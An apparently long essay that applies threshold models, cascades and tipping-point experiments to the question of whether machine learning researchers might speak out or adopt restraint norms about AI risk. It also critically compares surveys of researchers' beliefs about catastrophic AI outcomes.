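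Imagine 100 researchers, each of whom will voice concern about AI in public once a certain number of the others have. That number is the researcher's threshold. One has a threshold of 0, so she will speak even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first researcher prompts the one with threshold 1, those two prompt the one with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

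If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the average rises from 49.5 to 49.51, too little for any opinion survey to detect. But now only one researcher speaks, because nobody will act on the example of a single colleague. A journalist would probably describe the original group as alarmed and the altered group as calm apart from one eccentric, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter makes this point about newspaper reports of riots and warns against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does.

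To find where a group will end up, let F(r) be the share of its members whose thresholds are r or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have acted by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r, meaning that the share who have acted equals the share with thresholds at or below that level. Counting people instead of shares gives these figures for the two groups:

| Already speaking | Willing to speak, original group | Willing to speak, altered group |
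|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 51 | 51 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the original group, each new speaker makes one more person willing to speak, until everyone has spoken. The altered group stops at one speaker. It has another equilibrium, with all 100 people speaking, but cannot reach it on its own. If either of the two people with threshold 2 spoke up anyway, the other would join her and everyone else would follow, so the group's tipping point is two speakers.

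### Why similar groups behave differently

The altered group may look contrived, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, is just under 12.2, about six people in 100 end up acting. When it is just over 12.2, nearly all of them do. With the wider curve, a few more people have very low thresholds, and they are enough to set off the many people whose thresholds are near the average. A norm can therefore spread further among researchers whose willingness to act varies more, even if the average is no higher.

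Personal ties also affect whether a researcher reaches her threshold. Suppose she needs half of a 100-person group to speak before she will, and 48 have spoken. She has 20 friends in the group, 15 of whom have spoken. If she gives friends twice the weight of strangers, her weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so she speaks.

Luck also matters. Granovetter imagines drawing groups of 100 at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. About 37% of these groups would contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% would contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1, so about half of the groups would produce at most one actor. By the same reasoning, two AI companies could hire from the same pool and have staff with similar views, yet differ greatly in how many of them speak out.

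A threshold describes how a person behaves, not what they think is right. Granovetter cites David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom neither approved of breaking the law nor particularly wanted to do it. They joined in because they would have lost status by holding back. Bicchieri's conditional followers have thresholds too, but they also care about what others think people should do, so the number of people speaking up may not be enough to change their behaviour.

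Thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Granovetter reports one serious attempt, by David Dozier, who used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier related the women's thresholds to their characteristics in 18 villages and used the results to predict adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained more than half the variation in thresholds, his model did far better than standard methods, but below that level it did worse. Granovetter was cautious even about the successes, because some of the characteristics may have been consequences of adoption.

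### Why people follow one another

Researchers might adopt a safety norm after their colleagues do because they learn from those colleagues, fear for their own reputations, or want support from several people they know. Any of these reasons can produce a cascade, and a simple count of adopters may not show which one is responsible. The reason affects how fast the cascade moves and what could stop or reverse it.

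In 1992, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled cascades in which people learn from others' decisions. As the review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes the model, people receive private evidence and decide one after another, seeing what their predecessors did. Suppose researchers are judging whether a model is dangerous, and each one's private evidence is right two times in three. If the first two call it safe, a third whose own evidence suggests danger should still call it safe, because two verdicts outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a hundred reassuring verdicts carry no more information than the first two. If people who find the evidence evenly balanced follow their own evidence, the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five.

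An information cascade can start after two people and spread quickly through a large group. It rests on so little evidence that one good public test of the model could reverse it, even after a hundred people have agreed. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) notes that wrong cascades do not form if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, because someone will eventually see evidence too convincing to set aside.

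In the reputational version, people already know what they think but hide it. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which *Modelling social norms* (2024) defines as publicly expressing preferences that differ from one's private ones. Kuran used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Citizens who hated their governments had pretended otherwise, so each underestimated how many would join a protest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied similar reasoning to norms. In what he called a norm cascade, each person who breaks with the old norm makes it easier for the next person to do so.

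The theory of preference falsification predicts a long period of apparent calm followed by sudden change. Evidence about colleagues' real opinions might end the calm in days. A new technical result would do little to end it, because people are not silent for lack of evidence about the danger. The change would then be hard to reverse, since people can't easily forget what their colleagues admitted. Some of the new consensus may also be pretence, if people who still prefer the old norm find it wiser to keep quiet.

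Some researchers may say the risk is small because their colleagues' calm has persuaded them, and others may say so while privately believing it is large, which is preference falsification. A secret ballot could distinguish the two groups, because only the second would vote that the risk is large.

In complex contagion, a person usually needs exposure from several different sources to adopt a behaviour. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, contrast this with simple contagion, in which a single exposure can be enough, as with a virus. The sociologist Damon Centola tested complex contagion in an online health community and found, according to *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, that a behaviour spread better through tight clusters of contacts than through random networks. People in a cluster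 hear from several adopters, who also know one another.

Suppose that engineers will refuse a risky project only after two close colleagues have refused one. If the only tie between two companies is one pair of engineers who know each other, the practice could become universal at the first company without ever starting at the second. The practice needs many ties between the companies to spread from one to the other, which network researchers call a wide bridge. A single tie is enough to spread news of a resignation, but probably not enough to spread the willingness to resign.

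Complex contagion is therefore fast within a cluster and slow between clusters, and it can stop at a company's boundary. A norm that has taken hold should be fairly stable, because a person with five supportive colleagues still has four if one gives up. Reversal would also tend to go cluster by cluster. *Catalyzing communities of research rigour champions* summarises a talk in which Centola adds that colleagues who have not adopted a practice exert pressure too. An engineer surrounded by two adopters and thirty non-adopters has plenty of evidence that the practice is odd.

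### A committed quarter

The best-known experiment on critical mass is a naming game. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, each player and a random partner typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own pair's choices. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who pushed a different name.

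The confederates made up between 15% and 31% of a group. In the five groups where they were below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups at or above 25%, most players adopted it, and at 31% everyone did. In one pair of groups, the name caught on only in the group that had one more confederate. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the results from these ten groups suggest a tipping point between the two.

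A quarter can win while most encounters still favour the old name if players judge by only a few recent encounters. Centola and colleagues assume that players choose whichever name would have paid best in those encounters, and they estimate that people remembered about twelve. If 25% of partners use the new name, a player has roughly a 1 in 70 chance of meeting it in more than half of her last twelve rounds. At 15%, the chance is below 1 in 1,000. Each switch makes the next more likely, so chance switches accumulate over many rounds. Players with shorter memories would meet such runs more often, so a smaller minority could succeed. For large populations with twelve-round memories, the tipping point in the model is 24.3%.

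Later work has kept the idea of a critical mass but gives a wider range of estimates for its size. Everall and colleagues reviewed simulations and empirical studies and found average tipping points of 24% and 27% respectively, with a range from 10% to 43%. Their evidence includes the naming game, so their review is only partly an independent check. Another review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), gives published estimates from 3.5% to 40%.

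Simulations help explain the spread. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) finds that longer memories raise the critical mass and that a minority just large enough to overturn a convention may take a very long time to do so. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) concludes from the literature that tipping is robust but that the threshold depends on both cognition and network structure.

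The appeal of the two options also matters. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), language models played a naming game and were biased towards some names. Overturning a name they favoured took a larger committed minority. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct were so biased that they abandoned the less favoured name without any committed minority. People in the human experiment had little reason to prefer one made-up convention to another, but people usually do have reasons to prefer some norms about work to others.

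### When a costly norm survives

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a norm that people come to dislike. They divided 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, into 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. Players met random partners and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. Then, one by one and at random, players began to earn more from green, until all of them would have been better off if the group switched. A player whose choice differed from her partner's paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group chose the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the largest penalties.

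Andreoni and colleagues calculate the tipping point as

0.5 − 0.5 × (b / p)

where b is the extra payment for choosing one's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty for a mismatch. If b is 14% of p, the tipping point is 43%. If b is 40% of p, it falls to 30%. A person may switch before then if she thinks her example will speed up the change. Her own threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × (b / p), where γ is the number of rounds she thinks she will save. With a tipping point of 43%, someone who expects to save three rounds will switch once 22% of the others have.

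| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that changed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger benefit from changing | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for backing the winning colour longest | 43% | 3 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 |
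| Poll of players' preferences | 43% | 5 |

The model predicted that groups would change only if their tipping point was below 35%. This prediction was correct for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions.

Players who could set the penalty themselves made it too high and tended to raise it over time, especially after a mismatch had cost them money. They stood to gain from the change but punished the disruption it required. A team that wants safer practices but resents the colleague who delays a release may be doing the same.

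The players all knew how preferences were shifting, so pluralistic ignorance cannot explain why blue persisted. Even so, a poll changed the outcome in most groups, apparently because it led players to expect others to switch at about the same time. Faster feedback had a much smaller effect and often discouraged early switchers, who quickly saw that most players were still choosing blue. This is fairly strong evidence that a silent majority sometimes needs a shared signal as well as accurate beliefs about what its members want.

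Early switchers tended to be people who tolerated risk and disliked conformity. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. Rewards for leadership produced more early switchers, but only half of the groups tipped, since a norm changes only if slightly less bold people follow.

### Groups without a tipping point

All of this assumes that a tipping point exists. In *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) used mathematical models and simulations to study when one does, with female genital cutting as their example. If every family wants to match its neighbours and all families have the same threshold, a campaign that converts more than that share of families will bring over the rest. But real families differ in how they value the practice itself, and these differences can remove the tipping point.

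Suppose 30% of researchers will speak up regardless of what others do, 30% never will, and the other 40% have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%. When half of all researchers are speaking up, half are willing to (30% plus half of 40%), so the share stays there. If an alarming event briefly raised the share to 70%, only 58% would be willing to continue, and the share would drift back to half. People influence one another throughout, but no event would start a cascade to everyone unless it changed people's thresholds.

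Efferson and colleagues also found that campaigns often recruit the wrong people. In a group of 100 researchers, for example, 20 sympathisers might have a threshold of 10, 60 others a threshold of 35, and 20 sceptics a threshold of 90. Suppose a campaign can permanently win over any 20 of them. If it picks the sympathisers, it stops there, because nobody else will join until at least 35 people have. A random 20 would bring in the remaining sympathisers and then the rest of the middle group, for a total of 84. Winning over the 20 sceptics would bring in everyone.

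Sceptics are hard to persuade. Efferson and colleagues cite a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities in which the people most in favour of female genital cutting were the least likely to respond. They therefore recommend targeting a representative sample, which also works better when people mostly associate with those who agree with them. The usual path into AI safety, through campus groups and mentoring programmes, recruits heavily from people who are already sympathetic. This trains specialists well, but in this model it relies on peer influence to persuade the most resistant people.

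Group identity can hinder the spread of a norm more than variety among people does. In 1956, a council of local leaders in the Meru district of Kenya banned female genital cutting. Many people regarded the council as servants of the colonial power. Thousands defied the ban, and some girls cut one another with razor blades. Efferson and colleagues describe them as partly asserting their identity against outsiders. In their models, two groups that each want to differ from the other can settle on opposite practices and keep them.

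Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested whether group identity can stop a new norm from spreading among American voters around the 2020 election. They formed all-Republican and all-Democratic groups, whose members earned money by matching a partner's choice. Once a group had a norm, the researchers changed the payments of half its members to favour the other option. When the options were the symbols @ and #, the change spread well beyond those members, reaching 69% of the maximum possible spillover on average. When the options were pictures of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden, with identical payments, the researchers detected no spillover, and the players kept losing money through mismatches. If machine learning researchers come to see safety practices as the mark of a rival group, a critical mass that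 would otherwise be enough to spread those practices may have very little effect.

### From the laboratory to a profession

Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to be a universal value. Applying it to ML researchers would be a mistake, partly because it refers to the share of confederates in a group, and they used the new name in every round, however often it failed. A survey respondent who is worried about AI has made no such commitment, and may adopt a norm only after 60% of colleagues have. If a quarter of conference authors say they are worried, the committed minority could still be only 2% of the total.

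Researchers can also lose more than the players in the experiment. The two names were equally good, and a player who switched too early lost only a few small payments, but a researcher who speaks out may risk a job, a visa or shares in her company. By Andreoni and colleagues' formula, higher penalties move the tipping point towards 50%. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) finds, in a model of another behaviour that requires sacrifice, that the same intervention can tip a group, do little or cause a backlash, depending on the size of the sacrifice and how much people care about fairness.

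Restraint is harder still, because a company that can free-ride on its rivals' restraint may have no reason to match it. Granovetter allows for people who join a riot when half the crowd has joined and leave when 90% have, and he notes that in a crowd containing such people, the number of rioters may never settle. A company would fit that pattern if it slowed down when two rivals did but raced ahead when all of them did.

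The naming game mixed its players at random, but engineers are divided among employers, so a percentage for the whole field is ambiguous. If 250 of 1,000 engineers at four equal-sized companies are committed to a norm, they could be a quarter of the engineers at each company or all the engineers at one. Just 63 committed engineers at one company would be about 6% of the total and a quarter of that company's engineers, which could be enough to tip the company if the laboratory figure held there.

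Researchers also differ in status. The theory that Centola and colleagues tested is about people with the same power and resources as everyone else. In a research group, the director's view may count for more than those of ten students. A famous professor can speak at little risk to his career, but his example may not persuade a junior colleague who knows that she lacks his protection. Everall and colleagues advise against relying on people who are highly central in a network and suggest starting in trusted communities, with people of moderate views.

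Finally, players in these games learned the result of each choice at once, whereas a researcher may wait years to find out whether others will join her. In *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, Gërxhani and Bruggeman (2015) ran an experiment with a delay between people's support for a change and the change itself. Both the delay and a larger critical mass made groups more likely to keep a norm they disliked. Talking helped players coordinate their immediate choices but helped much less with later ones. This is a serious problem for promises about future AI models, because a company must decide whether to prepare for restraint long before it can see whether its competitors will keep their word.

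## What researchers say they believe about the risks

Several groups have surveyed machine learning researchers since 2016, and the answers give a rough idea of how many might join a cascade if one began. The surveys are a less certain guide to what people want than the payments in laboratory games, which experimenters set themselves. Most respondents publish research. Some work at companies, but none of the large surveys separates out the technical staff of frontier companies.

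### Five percent, three times running

Katja Grace has led all four waves of the longest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Each time, she and her colleagues write to every researcher they can reach who has published in a set of leading venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the fullest account of the method. For that wave, the team emailed 20,066 people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences or in one journal. About 1,600 addresses failed. Of the other 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question between 11 and 24 October 2023, a response rate of 15%.

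AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would one day exist, and defined it as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts also asked roughly half of them how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The questions were nearly identical in the two earlier waves.

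| Wave | Fieldwork | Authors who answered | Response rate | Median probability of "extremely bad" | Want "more" or "much more" priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

A median of 5% means that at least half of respondents gave 5% or more. In 2023, 58% did. The share was similar among authors with over 10,000 citations, at 56%, but lower among people who had spent more than 20 years in their field, at 48%.

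The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The drop may come from the kind of researchers AI Impacts added rather than from falling concern, because it expanded the survey from two publication venues to six.

Answers to the priority question are easy to over-interpret because AI Impacts defined safety research broadly. The definition included work on biased models and policy research on maximising the public benefits of AI, so a researcher whose only concern is unfair hiring software could sincerely answer "much more".

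In 2023, AI Impacts also asked directly for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the question. For the version about "future AI advances" in general, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. For the version that added "within the next 100 years", the median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. For the version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.

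*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that respondents as a group thought a disaster as bad as human extinction was more likely to result from losing control of AI than from AI in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Perhaps they gave it a higher probability because the phrase suggests how the disaster would happen. The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording, so a change between surveys that use different wording doesn't mean much unless it is larger than that gap.

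### The people who did not reply

In the survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but only 15% of the authors contacted replied. The true share among all those contacted could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the non-respondents would have given that answer, to about 94%, if all of them would have. The 58% figure is therefore only as reliable as the argument that people who replied resemble people who didn't.

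In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*, Grace argues that the survey probably didn't attract mainly researchers who were already worried about AI. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50, which should attract people with no strong views. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few quit when extinction came up. Her best check is to look at respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Alarm is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, and their median risk estimate was also 5%.

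This is a good answer to the claim that worried people were overrepresented in the survey. But if people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same answer as people who have studied it, 5% may just be what people write when something seems unlikely but they can't rule it out.

AI Impacts discusses a related worry, that the way a question is asked can greatly change the answer. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group of people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". They gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than usual. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, this effect has appeared only once. She adds that someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to use a whole number would write 0 or 1, whereas many respondents wrote 10% or more. Most respondents probably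 did not mean one in a million, but this doesn't make their 5% a considered belief, and Grace regards the forecasts as rough estimates.

Some sceptics declined to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), did so after reading the 2023 questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. AI Impacts invited people who declined the 2024 wave to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them cited the consequences they expected such research to have. Twelve responses are too few to estimate how common that attitude is.

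Other groups were also under-represented, and the resulting biases partly cancel out. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

### How likely, or how worrying?

A survey from University College London (UCL) seems to contradict all this. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people with AI papers on a preprint server to answer questions between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities and research organisations. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, about 3% named existential risk and 4% named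 alignment and control, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

The two teams disagree about how good this sample is. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace puts it at 4%, counting only the responses the UCL team analysed, and compares it with her own 15%, which counts anyone who answered at least one question. The gap is narrower when both surveys are measured by completion. About 5% of the people UCL invited finished the survey, compared with 14% of those AI Impacts reached. Grace also criticises the UCL team for discarding a fifth of the completed surveys, but the team says it kept only those where the respondent had ticked the consent box. AI Impacts still has the stronger sample, though the great majority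 of authors did not answer either survey.

The contrast comes mainly from the questions, not the samples. The 3% is the share of respondents who named extinction as their greatest worry, and the 5% is the median probability that respondents gave it. Suppose 100 researchers each see a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction and are certain that it will spread misinformation widely. If misinformation worries them more, AI Impacts would report a median of 10%, while UCL would report that nobody named extinction, because it asked only about the greatest worry.

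The two teams got similar answers when they asked similar questions. In 2023, AI Impacts had 1,345 authors rate 11 scenarios for the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, ahead of manipulation of public opinion at 79%. The UCL respondents also chose disinformation most often from a list of possible harms. In both surveys, authors most commonly feared what people will do with AI.

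The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories and counted "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%) and alignment and control (4.0%). Together these five come to at most 12%, since one answer could fall into up to three categories, and that is more than any single category in the table. But pooling only these would be unfair, and when O'Donovan and colleagues pooled four kinds of misuse and overuse, they got nearly 25%.

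O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question about the risks, rather than asking for a probability, so that respondents could say what they had in mind. They argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, hides how uncertain and varied their views are, and leaves no room for anyone who would frame the risks differently. They cite research in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step removed.

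Grace defends the surveys by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are better than nothing. Even poor guesses can correct a false belief. The surveys show that some people who work in AI do worry about extinction, though people used to say that nobody did. She concedes that researchers seem to express more concern about other issues, and that it isn't clear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction.

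People who name existential risk unprompted are probably the most likely to speak out first, because the subject is already on their minds. Someone who writes 10% when asked, and then forgets about it, is unlikely to speak first, but she may be slow to disapprove of a colleague who does, and she might join in once enough others have. If so, the UCL question roughly indicates how many people have a low threshold for speaking out, and the AI Impacts question how many could follow them.

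### Worried and enthusiastic

Researchers who take the risks seriously are often keen on the technology too. In the UCL survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard. It classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

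The UCL team asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of task, is inevitable. About half agreed and a quarter disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% versus 1%), and much more likely to think that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Persuading researchers that very powerful systems are coming may therefore make them both more worried and more eager to build such systems. That would weaken the hope that taking AI seriously will lead to a norm of restraint.

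Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. In Bicchieri's terms, this is a personal belief about what ought to happen. It could support a norm of disclosure or testing, but only if researchers also thought their colleagues held it.

In a 2025 survey, Severin Field studied why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (10%) replied. The respondents were a mix of safety researchers, other AI researchers and engineers. Field found two clusters of opinion: AI as a tool that people can control, and AI as an agent that they may not be able to control.

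In Field's survey, 78% of the 111 respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Field concluded that better communication should start with basic concepts. The evidence fits that view, but it would look the same if people who find the subject implausible don't read about it. Even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

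The 78% figure is close to a statement of a norm because it is about what researchers should do, but it covers only whether they should be concerned.

### How fast researchers want to go

Questions about the pace of AI are the most relevant to the restraint norm. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 authors which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". About 35% chose somewhat or much slower, 27% the current speed, and 38% somewhat or much faster. The question asked them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear of losing to a rival. The 35% is therefore the share who would like everyone to slow down together, and doesn't measure how many would slow down first.

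The UCL team used a blunter statement, that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents disagreed and 29% agreed. Some of those who disagreed may well be content with the current speed rather than in favour of slowing down. Field instead asked when we should build AGI, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces the question. The options were never, "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", and as fast as possible. Someone could choose the second option and still welcome faster progress in medical imaging.

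In late 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35% from 2023, because the 2023 question was about all AI progress and had no option to stop. A researcher may want to halt the few largest projects while hoping for faster progress everywhere else. The result may still reflect a real change in opinion, and it would be surprising if the events of 2026 had changed nobody's mind. Measuring that change would require asking the 2023 question again, with respondents who had published at the same venues.

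### What selection does

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders of the field that works on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026, before the summit, its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The AI authors who answered the most similar question in 2023, about the next 100 years, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14%.

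The attendees may know more about the subject than the average author. But, as the organisers pointed out, they also chose their careers because they thought the danger was serious. This selection effect can be large. Suppose that one researcher in ten is very worried, and that very worried researchers are twenty times as likely as others to attend such a meeting. Nearly 70% of the attendees will then be very worried, even if nobody has changed their mind.

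Self-selection can also raise estimates among people who aren't experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the first of the AI Impacts extinction questions. Before the event began, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, higher than that of the summit's specialists. The wording was slightly different and two years had passed, but people who attend an evening event on existential risk are clearly not a representative sample.

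Even at the summit, giving a risk a high probability did not determine what people wanted to do about it. Of the attendees, 73% wanted the field to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power over others. Attendees overall leaned very slightly towards spending less on preventing AI systems themselves from taking over, mainly because of those who expected AGI later.

### After 2023

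AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace wrote her defence in 2025. They were out by the autumn of 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the 1,580 respondents were mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

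Alexander uses these figures to argue that fear of AI is not a marketing ploy by AI companies, and they support that argument well. But they are weak evidence that concern is growing, because in 2023, 51% of respondents had already given a probability of at least 10% under one of the three wordings, and 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander thinks current numbers would probably be higher than those of 2024, which is plausible but a guess.

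The best recent evidence of people changing their minds comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated questions from the summer of 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting) had raised their expectations of AI's impact, which doesn't necessarily mean they expect more harm. Because the institute surveys the same panel each time, new respondents probably don't explain the change.

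The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, did include questions about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. These forecasts don't show whether the 5% estimate for extinction has risen, because a single plane crash could meet the threshold of 50 deaths.

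Most of the panel's experts are not ML researchers either. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes an earlier wave, in which the 277 experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff from policy think tanks. The panel's median could rise a lot even if no conference author became more worried.

### A flat line and what it can hide

In the AI Impacts surveys, the share of authors who wanted more priority for safety research rose by 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, the clearest change in the series. The whole increase came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Over the same years, the median probability that authors gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change. Authors seem to have become more supportive of safety research without becoming more afraid, which is roughly what we would expect if papers such as *Concrete Problems in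 AI Safety* had succeeded in presenting it as ordinary machine learning.

The share has barely risen since 2022, from 69% to 72%, but respondents were judging priority relative to the present. Safety papers became much more common at leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. If respondents noticed, roughly the same share was asking for a higher level of priority in 2024 than in 2022.

The flat median could also hide a good deal of movement, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. If another 20% answered exactly 5% and the remaining 38% answered higher, that last group could grow to almost half of all respondents and the median would still be 5%.

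The median also wouldn't change if researchers came to think that the same danger was closer, because the question has no date in it. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. A 5% risk in 24 years is more pressing than a 5% risk in 38, and a researcher who made that adjustment might well consider speaking up or changing projects.

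AI Impacts also contacts a new list of authors each time. If most newcomers to a growing field were unworried while established researchers were becoming more worried, the two trends could cancel out. Both the UCL survey and the latest AI Impacts wave date from 2024, so researchers who first published in 2025 have not been eligible for any of the four AI Impacts waves. The UCL answers were already two years old when 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

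## What researchers think their colleagues believe

A worried researcher decides whether to speak up based on her impression of her colleagues' views rather than the median survey response, and people can be badly wrong about what others privately think.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what the majority believes, though social scientists often use the term more narrowly. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes cases in which most people privately hold one opinion, wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite, and so act against their own view.

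Suppose somebody asks 100 researchers whether worried colleagues should warn the public, and also asks them to guess how many of the 100 will say yes. If 50 say yes and nearly everyone guesses about 50, the group is divided and nearly everyone knows it. If 80 say yes and the guesses run from 60 to 100 with an average of 80, people are ill informed, but their errors cancel out. If 80 say yes and most people guess 30, a large majority may stay silent because each member feels outnumbered. Publishing the true figure would probably change much only in this last case.

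### Drinking at Princeton, jobs in Riyadh

In the classic demonstration, from 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Students typically rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student, which can't be right for the student body as a whole. An uneasy student who laughs along at a party knows that her own laughter is partly put on, but assumes everyone else's is sincere.

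Prentice and Miller also followed students over a semester. The men's own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, while the women's did not. If researchers are like those men, some who keep quiet about their concerns about AI for long enough may stop being concerned.

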